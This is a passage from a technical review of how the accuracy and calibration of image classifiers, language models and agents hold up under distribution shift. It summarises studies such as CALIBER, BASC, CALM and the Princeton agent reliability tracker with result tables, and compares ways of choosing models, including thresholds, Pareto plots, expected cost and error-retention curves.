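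The next table shows results averaged over nine transfers between styles in Office-Home. The network is a version of CDAN, the adaptation method from the previous section, and ECE uses bins of equal size. CPCS and TransCal are weighted methods, and Wang and colleagues proposed TransCal.

| Recalibration | ECE | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 points | 1 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 16.7 points | 1.87 |
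| CPCS | 24.4 points | 1.46 |
| TransCal | 22.1 points | 1.57 |
| Estimated accuracy | 7.9 points | 2.50 |
| Labels from the new style | 5.2 points | 2.86 |

All the methods that relied on old labels alone for accuracy set the temperature too low on average. Calibrating to the estimated accuracy came close to the result with new labels. TransCal's poor result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that weighting clearly improved on ordinary temperature scaling. The two teams used different adaptation methods and combinations of styles, and each found its own method best. Penso's thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), repeats that existing methods often fail when the sources differ greatly, but it includes the same method, so it isn't independent support.

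The new method needs a good estimate of overall accuracy, which requires real shifts to affect accuracy in much the same way as the artificial distortions did. Afrin and Shihab prove that no estimate from unlabelled data can be safe against every shift. For a model adapted from simulated images to real photographs with DANN, an older method, recalibration reduced ECE from 33.2 points to 13.1 using the estimated accuracy and to 2.3 using the true accuracy.

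Accuracy also has to fall by the same proportion at every level of confidence. Penso and Goldberger support this with a graph for one pair of styles, but it seems doubtful in general. If the ratio is 2/3, the estimated accuracy of any group of new answers can't exceed 67%, even if the most confident answers are still nearly always right.

This assumption probably failed for DANN's move from product pictures to real-world photographs. Calibrating to the estimated accuracy gave an ECE of 18.6 points, worse than the 15.9 without any correction. Calibrating to the true accuracy reduced it only to 12.6, while ordinary temperature scaling gave 10.9. A temperature fitted to labels for the photographs gave 1.2.

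## Language models and agents

Companies seldom publish the training data of large language models, so researchers often can't tell whether a test question resembles those data or even appears in them. They therefore approximate distribution shift with changes that are likely to occur in use, such as questions on another subject or in another language, paraphrased instructions or, for agents, tools that return data in a new format.

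In many of these studies, the distribution shift is narrower than it sounds. For example, a team might train a model to report its confidence on maths problems and then test it on trivia. Trivia is new to the confidence training, but the model's original training data probably contained plenty of it.

### An early evaluation of both requirements

Early evaluations of language models mostly reported accuracy alone. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) scored 30 models separately on accuracy, calibration, robustness and four other qualities. They used 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and gave every model the same kind of prompt with five worked examples. To measure robustness, they made a set of alterations to the text, such as adding typos, and recorded the worst accuracy across them.

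Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across all scenarios, partly because robustness was measured as accuracy on altered text, and models that are good at a task tend to score higher on that too. There were still large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories, but its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on the altered text.

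Unlike robustness, calibration had no stable relation to accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The most accurate model was probably fairly robust, but its accuracy did not indicate how well calibrated it was. Liang and colleagues warn that some models may have been trained on the test questions and that the effect on the results is unknown.

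### Three ways to obtain a confidence

An image classifier returns a probability with each answer, whereas a language model returns text. Researchers get a confidence estimate from a language model in three main ways.

The first method uses token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence in an answer can be the probability of its letter, such as "B". For a longer answer, it can be the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. A variant called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true".

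The second is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The third is to sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. This requires no access to the model's internals but multiplies the compute needed.

Answer probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers can each mislead as measures of a model's confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that if a model's written reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the probability of C as the next answer is bound to be high, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Stated confidence is coarse. In their study, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agreement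 is misleading when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Comparisons of the three methods conflict. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities for the three models they could compare. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found P(True) better calibrated than stated confidence in five of six chat models, but they asked about every option of each question, and most options are wrong. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) averaged ECE over 36 combinations of reasoning model and data set, and found 19.7 points for the probabilities of the whole response, 26.8 for stated confidence, 29.6 for the probabilities of the final answer alone and 9.0 for agreement among 100 samples.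 A calibration result for a language model therefore depends on both the model and the method used to get its confidence.

### Hard questions and shifted questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their main analyses and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, most of them commercial, on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six were chat models, including GPT-4o. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%.

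The 9-point gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions and on reading comprehension. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

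The team built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and outputs the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each prediction.

| Margin allowed | Actual probability | Stated confidence | Confidence gap |
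|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 92.0% | 80.5% | −11.5 points |
| 1 year | 9.6% | 34.2% | +24.6 points |

Both rows use the same life tables and the same kind of question, but between them the probability of being right falls by 82 points and confidence falls by only 46. If someone had tuned a model on the 20-year questions and tested it on the 1-year ones, the result would have looked like a failure to generalize to an unfamiliar domain.

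A harder mix of questions is a covariate shift, so a model with exact probabilities would stay calibrated under it. Whether overconfidence comes from difficulty or from language still matters for the remedy. If a model is overconfident in Arabic only because the Arabic questions are harder, more Arabic training data may do little for its calibration. One way to check is to compare questions of equal difficulty, much as effective robustness compares models of equal accuracy. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy and 75% confidence on hard English questions. If both figures are the same on equally hard Arabic questions, the change of language has not added to its overconfidence. If its accuracy is the same but its confidence is 85%, the language accounts for another 10 points.

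LifeEval also separates calibration from accuracy unusually well, because even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time. The reasoning models and chat models had nearly the same accuracy (54.2% and 52.8%), but the reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the chat models. Across questions, stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The two groups also differ in size, age and maker, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

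Some of the data are sparse because the team kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. The team also departed from its plan by scoring LifeEval with probabilities from the life tables instead of counting each guess as right or wrong.

### How post-training changes confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through instruction tuning, which uses examples of good responses and people's preferences between responses. Earlier studies found that post-training harms calibration, but they always tested the tuned models in chat format, a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The format, rather than post-training, could have caused the harm.

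Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two. They tested three variants of each of six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They computed ECE from the token probabilities of all four options.

| Variant | Mean accuracy | Mean ECE | ECE of Llama 3.1 70B | ECE of Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 5.7 points | 6.2 points |
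| Tuned, no chat format | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 8.0 points | 38.4 points |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 10.9 points | 42.1 points |

Tuning caused most of the loss in calibration and the chat format added a little more, though both made the models more accurate. The loss ranged from about 2 points for the large Llama model to 32 for the small Gemma model.

The team suspected that the chat format matters because it presents the answer as the model's own. They tested this by placing identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asking the models how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were more confident in answers in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining, and it lowered ECE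 by an average of 10, 18 and 26 points for the three methods. But because three out of four options were wrong, anything that lowers confidence across the board would appear to improve calibration in this test.

Reasoning models usually go through a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that end in a right answer more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, whatever confidence the model states, so the training does not correct overstated confidence.

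Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models in this way, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They then measured the models' stated confidence on new maths problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | Implied mean confidence before → after |
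|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 76.1% → 78.9% | 20.8 → 21.1 points | 97% → 100% |
| 7B, GPQA | 35.7% → 38.6% | 41.9 → 60.9 points | 78% → 100% |
| 30B, maths | 75.1% → 83.3% | 13.7 → 16.2 points | 89% → 100% |
| 30B, GPQA | 54.0% → 59.9% | 24.8 → 40.0 points | 79% → 100% |

The last column estimates average confidence by adding ECE to accuracy, as in the earlier table on domain adaptation, which assumes overconfidence at every level. By this estimate, both models were originally less confident on the science questions than on maths, though still far too confident. After training, they stated almost 100% confidence on both subjects. AUROC on GPQA fell to 0.503 for both models, as expected if their stated confidence hardly varied. The training made the models more accurate on shifted questions but much worse calibrated on them. For the 7B model, a test on maths alone would have shown almost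 no change in ECE.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overconfidence in a different model family, Qwen2.5. The smallest model tested was already overconfident before any such training, with 14% accuracy on maths and an ECE of 77 points.

### Whether calibration training carries over

The obvious remedy is to add a reward for calibration. The usual one is based on the Brier score and penalizes the model by the squared difference between its stated confidence and a target. Finlay and colleagues argue that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence.

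Before the model starts reasoning, the only information available is the question, so the target should be the share of its attempts at that question that succeed. After it has answered, the target should be whether that particular answer is right. If the model solves a problem in six out of eight attempts, the early target is 75% for all eight, while the late target is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones. Their method, CALIBER, asks for both confidences and trains each on its own target:

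reward = correct + valid format + [1 − (early − success rate)²] + [1 − (late − correct)²]

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team trained the models only on maths problems and evaluated the late confidence. They tested them on GPQA, TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong). The table gives ECE in points for the 30B model. CoCA-lite is a simplified version of Li and colleagues' method, in which the model states its confidence only once, before answering.

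| Training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 16.2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 94.2 |
| CoCA-lite | 2.3 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 75.6 |
| CALIBER | 2.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 39.9 |

CALIBER transferred well to GPQA, fairly well to TriviaQA and poorly to SimpleQA. It was slightly less accurate than training on correctness alone, scoring 81.7% against 83.3% on maths and 58.0% against 59.9% on GPQA. The 7B model's ECE was 2.8 points on maths, 9.3 on GPQA, 8.2 on TriviaQA and 29.6 on SimpleQA.

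TriviaQA and SimpleQA both consist of factual questions, so the difference in results between them probably has more to do with difficulty than with subject. The 30B model, which was trained specifically for calibration, had an accuracy of 57% on TriviaQA and 5% on SimpleQA. Its mean confidence on SimpleQA was about 45%, well below its roughly 80% on maths but still about 40 points above its accuracy. This overconfidence on hard questions is another example of the hard-easy effect.

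The CoCA-lite results show that a low ECE can be misleading. On maths, CoCA-lite was almost as well calibrated as CALIBER, but its AUROC was 0.508, compared with CALIBER's 0.797, so its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. All four of its ECEs, and its Brier scores on maths and GPQA, match what it would get by stating about 80% confidence for every question. That is close to its 83% accuracy on maths but far from its 5% accuracy on SimpleQA. A developer who also measured AUROC on maths would therefore have had a warning before any shift.

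Stating confidence first can still improve calibration. Finlay and colleagues left out a central part of the original CoCA, which applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence and the correctness reward only to the answer. Li and colleagues used the full method, also training only on maths, and reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 54 to 9 points on maths and from 66 to 14 on factual questions. Li and colleagues also tried predicting correctness from the model's internal state with a small network, or from the question with a separate language model. Both could improve calibration on maths, but they did not consistently improve it on code and factual questions.

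To check whether the targets matter, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, giving the early confidence the late target and vice versa. On maths, the swapped version of the 7B model was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER (an ECE of 2.4 points against 2.8). On all three shifted sets, the swapped version was worse at both model sizes (12.8 points against 8.2 on TriviaQA for the 7B model). Choosing between the 7B versions by in-distribution ECE would therefore have selected the one that was worse calibrated after the shift. The reported maths errors may be slightly too low, because the team used the same 1,000 problems to choose which stage of training to report.

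### Calibrating on agreement when there are no labels

All of these training methods require problems with known answers. Zollo and colleagues use agreement between a model's own answers instead, in a method they call BASC. Sampling 100 answers to every question is expensive, but they show that two are enough if one pools the results. The method

1. collects questions without labels and samples two answers to each,
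2. gives the first answer a score, such as its token probability,
3. records whether the second answer agrees with the first, and
4. fits a rising step function from the score to the rate of agreement.

If the two answers agree for 70 out of 100 questions with scores near 0.9, a later answer with that score gets a confidence of 70%. In use, the model answers each question only once. The team proves that, with enough questions from the same distribution, this confidence matches the rate at which the model would repeat its answer. How well it matches accuracy depends on a second term:

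calibration error ≤ error in predicting agreement + difference between agreement and accuracy

A model that gives the same wrong answer to a question nine times out of ten has 90% agreement on that question, and collecting more unlabelled questions does not fix this.

The team tested three kinds of shift between the calibration questions and the test questions: between groups of languages in a multilingual maths set, between two maths sets, and between three sets of factual questions. They either recalibrated token probabilities directly or first trained a small model to predict agreement from the network's internal state. The table shows average ECE in points.

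| Source of confidence | New languages | New maths set | New factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, unadjusted | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Stated confidence | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 8.1 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| BASC on a learned score | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Without a shift, BASC had a lower average ECE with token probabilities (6.9 points) than with the learned score (8.3). With a shift, the token-probability version was worse than the learned-score version in all three columns, and when the shift was between maths sets, it was worse than no adjustment. This is probably because the same token probability corresponds to a different rate of agreement in each maths set. Recalibrated image models had the same problem.

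Estimating confidence from agreement among 100 samples requires no calibration set, so there is no fitted calibration that a shift could make outdated. This method still had an ECE of 14 points on factual questions, presumably because models often repeat the same false fact.

### Calibration methods that reduce accuracy

Some methods have the opposite effect to correctness-only training, improving calibration but making more answers wrong. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models to be less confident, using Alpaca, a collection of general questions and instructions. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, which differed from the training data in both content and format.

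Their method, CALM, raises the entropy of the model's predictions, whereas the test-time adaptation of image models described earlier lowers it. Maximising entropy alone would make every option equally probable and destroy the model's ability to answer. CALM therefore adjusts the training loss to raise entropy on held-out inputs, while requiring the model to remain as good as possible at its training task under that loss. The team compared CALM with two simpler versions and with calibration-aware fine-tuning, an existing method. One simpler version adds entropy to the training objective with a fixed weight, and the other alternates between task training and calibration without linking the two.

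The results for Mistral-7B show the conflict most clearly:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 33.5 points |
| Temperature scaling | 59.8% | 27.4 points |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 49.3% | 20.4 points |
| Fixed weight on entropy | 44.2% | 21.0 points |
| Alternating updates | 25.8% | 9.2 points |
| CALM | 51.6% | 8.2 points |

Alternating updates cut Mistral's ECE by 24 points, but left its accuracy barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. CALM reached a slightly lower ECE and lost less accuracy, though the drop was still 8 points.

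Giving up accuracy did not reliably improve calibration either. On Llama-3.1, alternating updates reduced accuracy from 66.8% to 39.6% and raised ECE from 17.8 to 24.4 points. On the same model, CALM lost 2.4 points of accuracy and lowered ECE to 10.5. CALM's accuracy changed by less than a point on the other two models.

Temperature scaling raised Llama's ECE from 17.8 to 25.1 points when the temperature was fitted outside the test domain. Fitting it on questions like those in the test reduced ECE to 2.2 points, far below CALM's 17.5 in the same setting. CALM therefore has an advantage only when developers have no labelled questions from the new domain. Its results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably between training runs.

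### Measuring both in agents

An agent might search the web or change a customer's order, so a shift can affect its tools as well as its instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, measures robustness by comparing an agent's accuracy under a change with its ordinary accuracy:

robustness = min(accuracy under the change / ordinary accuracy, 1)

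The team calculates this ratio for three changes. For fault robustness, tools time out or return errors. For environment robustness (called structural in later results), the information stays the same but its form changes, for example through reordered fields or renamed parameters. For prompt robustness, the agent gets a paraphrase of the instruction. The three measures of predictability are 1 − ECE, AUROC and 1 − Brier score, so higher is better for all three.

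The team uses two benchmarks. GAIA consists of open-ended questions that often require browsing the web or reading attached files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. The published version covers 15 models, one more than the preprint of February 2026. The preprint had an error in its formula for how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task, and agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test system or in copies on the web. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* corrects both problems and gives current results, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that looks up an answer can get the task right whatever the wording of the instruction, so such a leak could inflate robustness scores as well as accuracy.

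Fault robustness is at least 0.95 for 12 of the 15 agents, and structural robustness is mostly high too. Prompt robustness varies more, from 0.76 to 0.96, so agents often handle a broken tool better than a reworded request. The next table compares four of the agents, with ordinary accuracy and ECE in the last column, as before.

| Ordinary accuracy | Prompt robustness | Approximate accuracy with paraphrases | 1 − ECE | AUROC | Implied mean confidence |
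|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.90 | 72% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 100% |
| 74.6% | 0.84 | 63% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 82% |
| 50.3% | 0.96 | 48% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 76% |
| 16.7% | 0.83 | 14% | 0.36 | 0.57 | 81% |

The weakest of the 15 agents, with 16.7% accuracy, has almost the same prompt robustness as the agent with 74.6%. Prompt robustness is the share of its successes that an agent keeps when the prompt is reworded. The two scores are therefore similar even though the weakest agent's accuracy falls by about 3 points and the stronger agent's by about 12. An agent that solved only one task in 100 would get a perfect score if it still solved that task after every change. The tasks that a weak agent can solve may also be the easiest ones, where wording matters least.

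Ratios for weak agents are also less certain. Three more or fewer successes change the ratio by about 0.18 for an agent that solves 17 out of 100 tasks, but by 0.04 for one that solves 75. The cap at 1 removes half of this variation, since an agent that happens to do better after a change gets the same score as one whose performance stays the same.

Princeton University reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent frontier models, but discrimination has moved in different directions on the two benchmarks and has worsened in some cases.

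The improvement in calibration may be due in large part to higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but if an agent is always 100% confident, its calibration score equals its accuracy. The agent with 80.0% accuracy fits this description exactly. If the other agents in the table are overconfident throughout, those with 16.7% and 74.6% accuracy have nearly the same mean confidence, 81% and 82%. Their ECEs are 64 and 7 points, and almost all of the difference comes from their accuracy. Newer agents may therefore be better calibrated because their accuracy has risen towards a level of confidence that was always high. If so, the improvement would disappear on tasks that are hard for them.

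AUROC doesn't automatically rise with accuracy, which may be why it has not improved along with calibration. The most accurate of the 15 agents has the lowest AUROC, 0.54. It fails one task in five, and its confidence barely helps in deciding which tasks a person should check.

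## Judging a model on both requirements

There are four common ways to choose a model after measuring accuracy and calibration on the same shifted data. One can set a threshold for each requirement, keep only the Pareto-optimal models, calculate a weighted average, or work out the loss from each model's mistakes. The table applies all four to the models from the first section. A and C have 80% accuracy, with 95% and 80% confidence respectively. B and D have 60% accuracy, with 60% and 95% confidence. In the last two rows, a model can pass a case to a radiologist at a loss of 1.

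| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (accuracy at least 75%, calibration error at most 5 points) | fails calibration | fails accuracy | passes | fails both |
| Pareto plot | beaten by C | beaten by C | Pareto-optimal | beaten by all |
| Average of accuracy and (1 − calibration error) | 0.825 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| Cost per case if an error costs 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cost per case if an error costs 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

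C is best or joint best in every row, and D is always worst. Only the ranks of A and B depend on the method, so the choice of method matters most when no available model is good at both requirements.

### Thresholds and Pareto plots

Thresholds are easy to explain, and they prevent a model from making up for bad calibration with high accuracy. But a pass or fail doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold. A and D both fail the calibration limit, although A misses it by 10 points and D by 30. Results near a threshold also depend on chance. A model that gets 76% of 1,000 X-rays right passes, but the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 73% to 79%. A cautious hospital could require the bottom of the interval to reach 75%, which would take a measured accuracy of about 78%.

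A Pareto plot shows the margins but not whether any model is good enough. Without C, both A and B would be Pareto-optimal, yet neither meets the hospital's requirements. The plot also gives no reason to prefer one of them to the other.

The choice of robustness score can change which models are Pareto-optimal. Princeton University's tracker of AI agents takes the tasks an agent originally solved and scores robustness as the share it still solves after a change. The table compares this score with the approximate share of all tasks that the agent solves with reworded instructions.

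| Rank in the tracker | Calibration (1 − ECE) | Robustness | Approximate accuracy with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 72% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 48% |

The agents ranked 1st, 3rd, 6th and 7th are Pareto-optimal on calibration and the tracker's robustness score. If accuracy with paraphrases replaces the robustness score, the Pareto-optimal agents are the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 6th, all of which beat the 7th on both measures. Some of these differences are only 0.01 and could easily be chance, but a Pareto plot treats them the same as larger differences.

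### Two agents with the same average

The tracker ranks agents by a single reliability score, which is the plain average of three parts:

overall score = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency measures how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. The agents ranked 10th and 11th both score 0.76.

| | 10th | 11th |
|---|---|---|
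| Consistency | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Predictability | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Calibration (1 − ECE) | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 27.6% | 46.7% |
| Approximate accuracy with paraphrases | 25% | 37% |

The 10th agent's calibration error is 44 points, almost twice the 11th agent's 23. The 10th agent makes up for this with higher consistency and robustness, even though it solves fewer of the reworded tasks than the 11th. Accuracy is not part of the score, and calibration counts only through the Brier score.

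The tie also depends on the weights. If robustness counted for half of the score and the other two parts for a quarter each, the 10th agent would lead by 0.80 to 0.79. If predictability counted for half instead, the 11th would lead by 0.76 to 0.72. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the paper behind the tracker, acknowledges that other uses may need other weights and recommends looking at the individual measures.

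The component scores can also reward unhelpful behaviour. An agent that stated 50% confidence on every task would have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so its predictability would be 0.75, higher than that of nine of the 15 agents. One part of the consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that an agent solves in four out of five attempts gets 0.36, the same as a task it solves in one out of five, and a task it never solves gets a perfect 1.

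The paper treats any decline in safety as a separate constraint rather than including safety in the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score highly. Overconfidence can deserve the same treatment if an agent acts without human review, since nobody may catch a confident mistake. It then makes sense to set a minimum for calibration first and use an average only to compare the agents that meet it.

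### Expected cost

Costs give a way to choose weights that depends on how people will use the model. Suppose an error costs L and deferring a case to a person costs d. An answer with confidence c has an expected cost of (1 − c) × L, so answering is worthwhile when

c ≥ 1 − d / L

If an error carries a penalty of 10 and deferring carries a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. Model A is 95% confident, so it answers every case. It gets 20% of them wrong, for an average penalty of 2 per case. Model D also answers every case and gets 40% wrong, for an average penalty of 4. Models B and C defer every case, for an average penalty of 1.

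A is therefore worse than having no model and sending everything to the radiologist. Recalibrating it to 80% confidence would halve the cost.

If an error carries a loss of only 4 and deferral a loss of 1, the cut-off for answering is 75%. A and C both answer, with an expected loss of 0.8 each. D also answers, with an expected loss of 1.6, while B defers, with a loss of 1. A's overconfidence does no harm here, because answering is also the right decision at its true accuracy. A has a lower expected loss than B as long as the loss from an error is below 5, and B has the lower loss when it is between 5 and 20. Above 20, both defer everything. Neither A nor B is better in general, and a weighted average with fixed weights would not show this.

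Expected cost combines accuracy and calibration, because a model's confidence determines what it does and its accuracy determines how well that works. But a single cost can hide large differences between models. At an error cost of 10, B and C have the same expected cost only because both defer every X-ray. C's higher accuracy would be useful if its confidence varied. If it gave half of the X-rays 95% confidence and the other half 65%, and was right at those rates, it would answer the first half at an expected cost of 0.5 per case and defer the second half at a cost of 1, for an average of 0.75.

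The penalties are hard to set because someone has to decide how many unnecessary referrals are as bad as one missed pneumonia. The calculation above also assumes that the radiologist never makes a mistake. If the radiologist is wrong in 5% of deferred cases, the penalty for deferring rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the cut-off falls from 90% to 85%. An average can also hide the fact that most errors affect one group of patients, so a hospital should calculate the average penalty for each group as well.

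### When the abstention rate is fixed

Minderer and colleagues used costs to test whether a practitioner should prefer the more accurate or the better calibrated of two image models. They compared a large and a small version of BiT, a family of ResNets. The large model's error rate was 8 points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. Each model abstained on a fixed share of cases, starting with those in which it was least confident. At abstention rates up to 70%, the large model had the lower cost for every abstention cost they tried. They found the same result in the other model families and advise choosing the most accurate model in a family for this kind of use.

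However, this comparison hardly tests calibration. If a model has to defer 30% of its cases, it defers the 30% with the lowest confidence, whether those confidences are around 50% or around 95%. Any recalibration that keeps the cases in the same order would therefore leave the result unchanged.

The range of abstention costs adds little evidence either. At a fixed abstention rate,

cost = L × (share of all cases answered wrongly) + d × (share deferred)

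Both models defer the same share, so the second term is equal and the model with fewer wrong answers has the lower cost for any L and d. Minderer and colleagues did show that the large model made fewer mistakes on the cases it answered, which reflects its accuracy and discrimination. The two models were also far less evenly matched than A and B, since the accuracy gap was about nine times the ECE gap.

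In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough. They compare real models with an ideal one that ranks its answers perfectly, and attribute the real models' shortfall to five sources: noise in the data, limited model capacity, ranking errors, chance variation in a finite sample, and implementation problems or distribution shift. Recalibration that only rescales confidence does little to reduce the shortfall because it rarely changes the ranking, so they recommend methods that can reorder the answers.

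A fixed abstention rate is still realistic in some settings. Suppose a radiologist can recheck 300 X-rays a day. If the hospital waits until the evening and sends the 300 with the lowest confidence, it needs discrimination but not calibration. If the hospital must decide on each X-ray as it arrives, it needs a confidence cut-off, and one chosen on the old scanner may send the radiologist 800 X-rays a day from the new scanner, or only 50. A test of calibration should therefore fix the cut-off, for example at a level based on how harmful an error is compared with a recheck, and let the abstention rate change with the data.

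### Error-retention curves

The Shifts benchmark (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) averages over all abstention rates instead of picking one. It gives robustness and uncertainty equal importance, because no model can be robust to every shift and a model should at least be uncertain where it fails. Its data cover weather prediction, English-to-Russian translation, and the movements of vehicles around a self-driving car. The vehicle models are trained on data from dry weather in Moscow, and part of their test data comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

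The test sets mix familiar and shifted cases, since a model may do well on some shifted cases and badly on some familiar ones. To score a model, one

1. sorts its answers by uncertainty,
2. replaces the most uncertain answers with the correct ones,
3. recalculates the error over the whole data set,
4. repeats this until no original answers are left, and
5. measures the area under the resulting curve, called R-AUC.

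A lower R-AUC is better. If every answer is simply right or wrong and e is the error rate, the area works out as

R-AUC = e × [1 − e/2 − (1 − e) × AUROC]

R-AUC therefore combines accuracy and discrimination. A model with 60% accuracy that ranks every right answer above every wrong one scores 0.08, which is better than C's 0.10. C scores worse despite making half as many mistakes because its confidence doesn't help the radiologist find them.

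But the formula doesn't include the level of confidence. A and C both score 0.10, and B and D both score 0.20, so R-AUC can't detect the overconfidence that led to high losses for A and D. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) make the same objection in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*. They argue that these curves reflect only how error and uncertainty are related and don't evaluate the uncertainty estimates directly.

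For temperature forecasts, they also suggest dividing the typical size of the errors by the size the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means that the two match. On the Shifts weather data, a calibration error based on this comparison was 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for an ensemble of ten. However, a model that predicts the same uncertainty for every forecast can get a perfect score. Lakara and colleagues therefore combine the calibration error with a measure of how much the predicted uncertainty varies. As with other averages, a model can offset a worse result on one part of the combined score, such as calibration, with a better result on the other.

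In the vehicle data, ranking by R-AUC instead of overall error reversed the order of two ensembles. One used behavioural cloning, which learns to copy recorded movements, and the other used a more complex model of possible paths. The behavioural-cloning ensemble had the higher overall error (65.2 against 56.7 on a likelihood-based measure) but the lower R-AUC (10.6 against 15.2), so its uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes. However, behavioural cloning had the lower overall error when Malinin and colleagues instead measured the average distance from the true path, weighted by the model's confidence in each predicted path.

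The uncertainty measure that best detects a shift is not always the best at predicting errors. In the weather data, disagreement between ensemble members distinguished shifted cases from familiar ones much better than ordinary confidence did (AUROC of about 84% against 66%), but ordinary confidence was slightly better at identifying which predictions were good enough. A test based only on detecting unfamiliar data may therefore favour the wrong measure for deciding which cases a person should check.

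*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a later extension, adds the power consumption of cargo ships and brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The brain scan results include a trade-off. The models mark damaged tissue, and the overlap score measures how well their marks match those of experts. The table gives results for 25 scans from Ljubljana, a city not in the training data. U-Net is a convolutional network, and UNETR is a version with a transformer.

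| Model | Overlap score (higher is better) | R-AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net with dropout, single predictions | 48.4% | 8.76 |
| U-Net with dropout, five predictions averaged | 44.7% | 6.77 |
| UNETR, single models | 51.6% | 6.17 |
| UNETR, ensemble of five | 53.5% | 1.52 |

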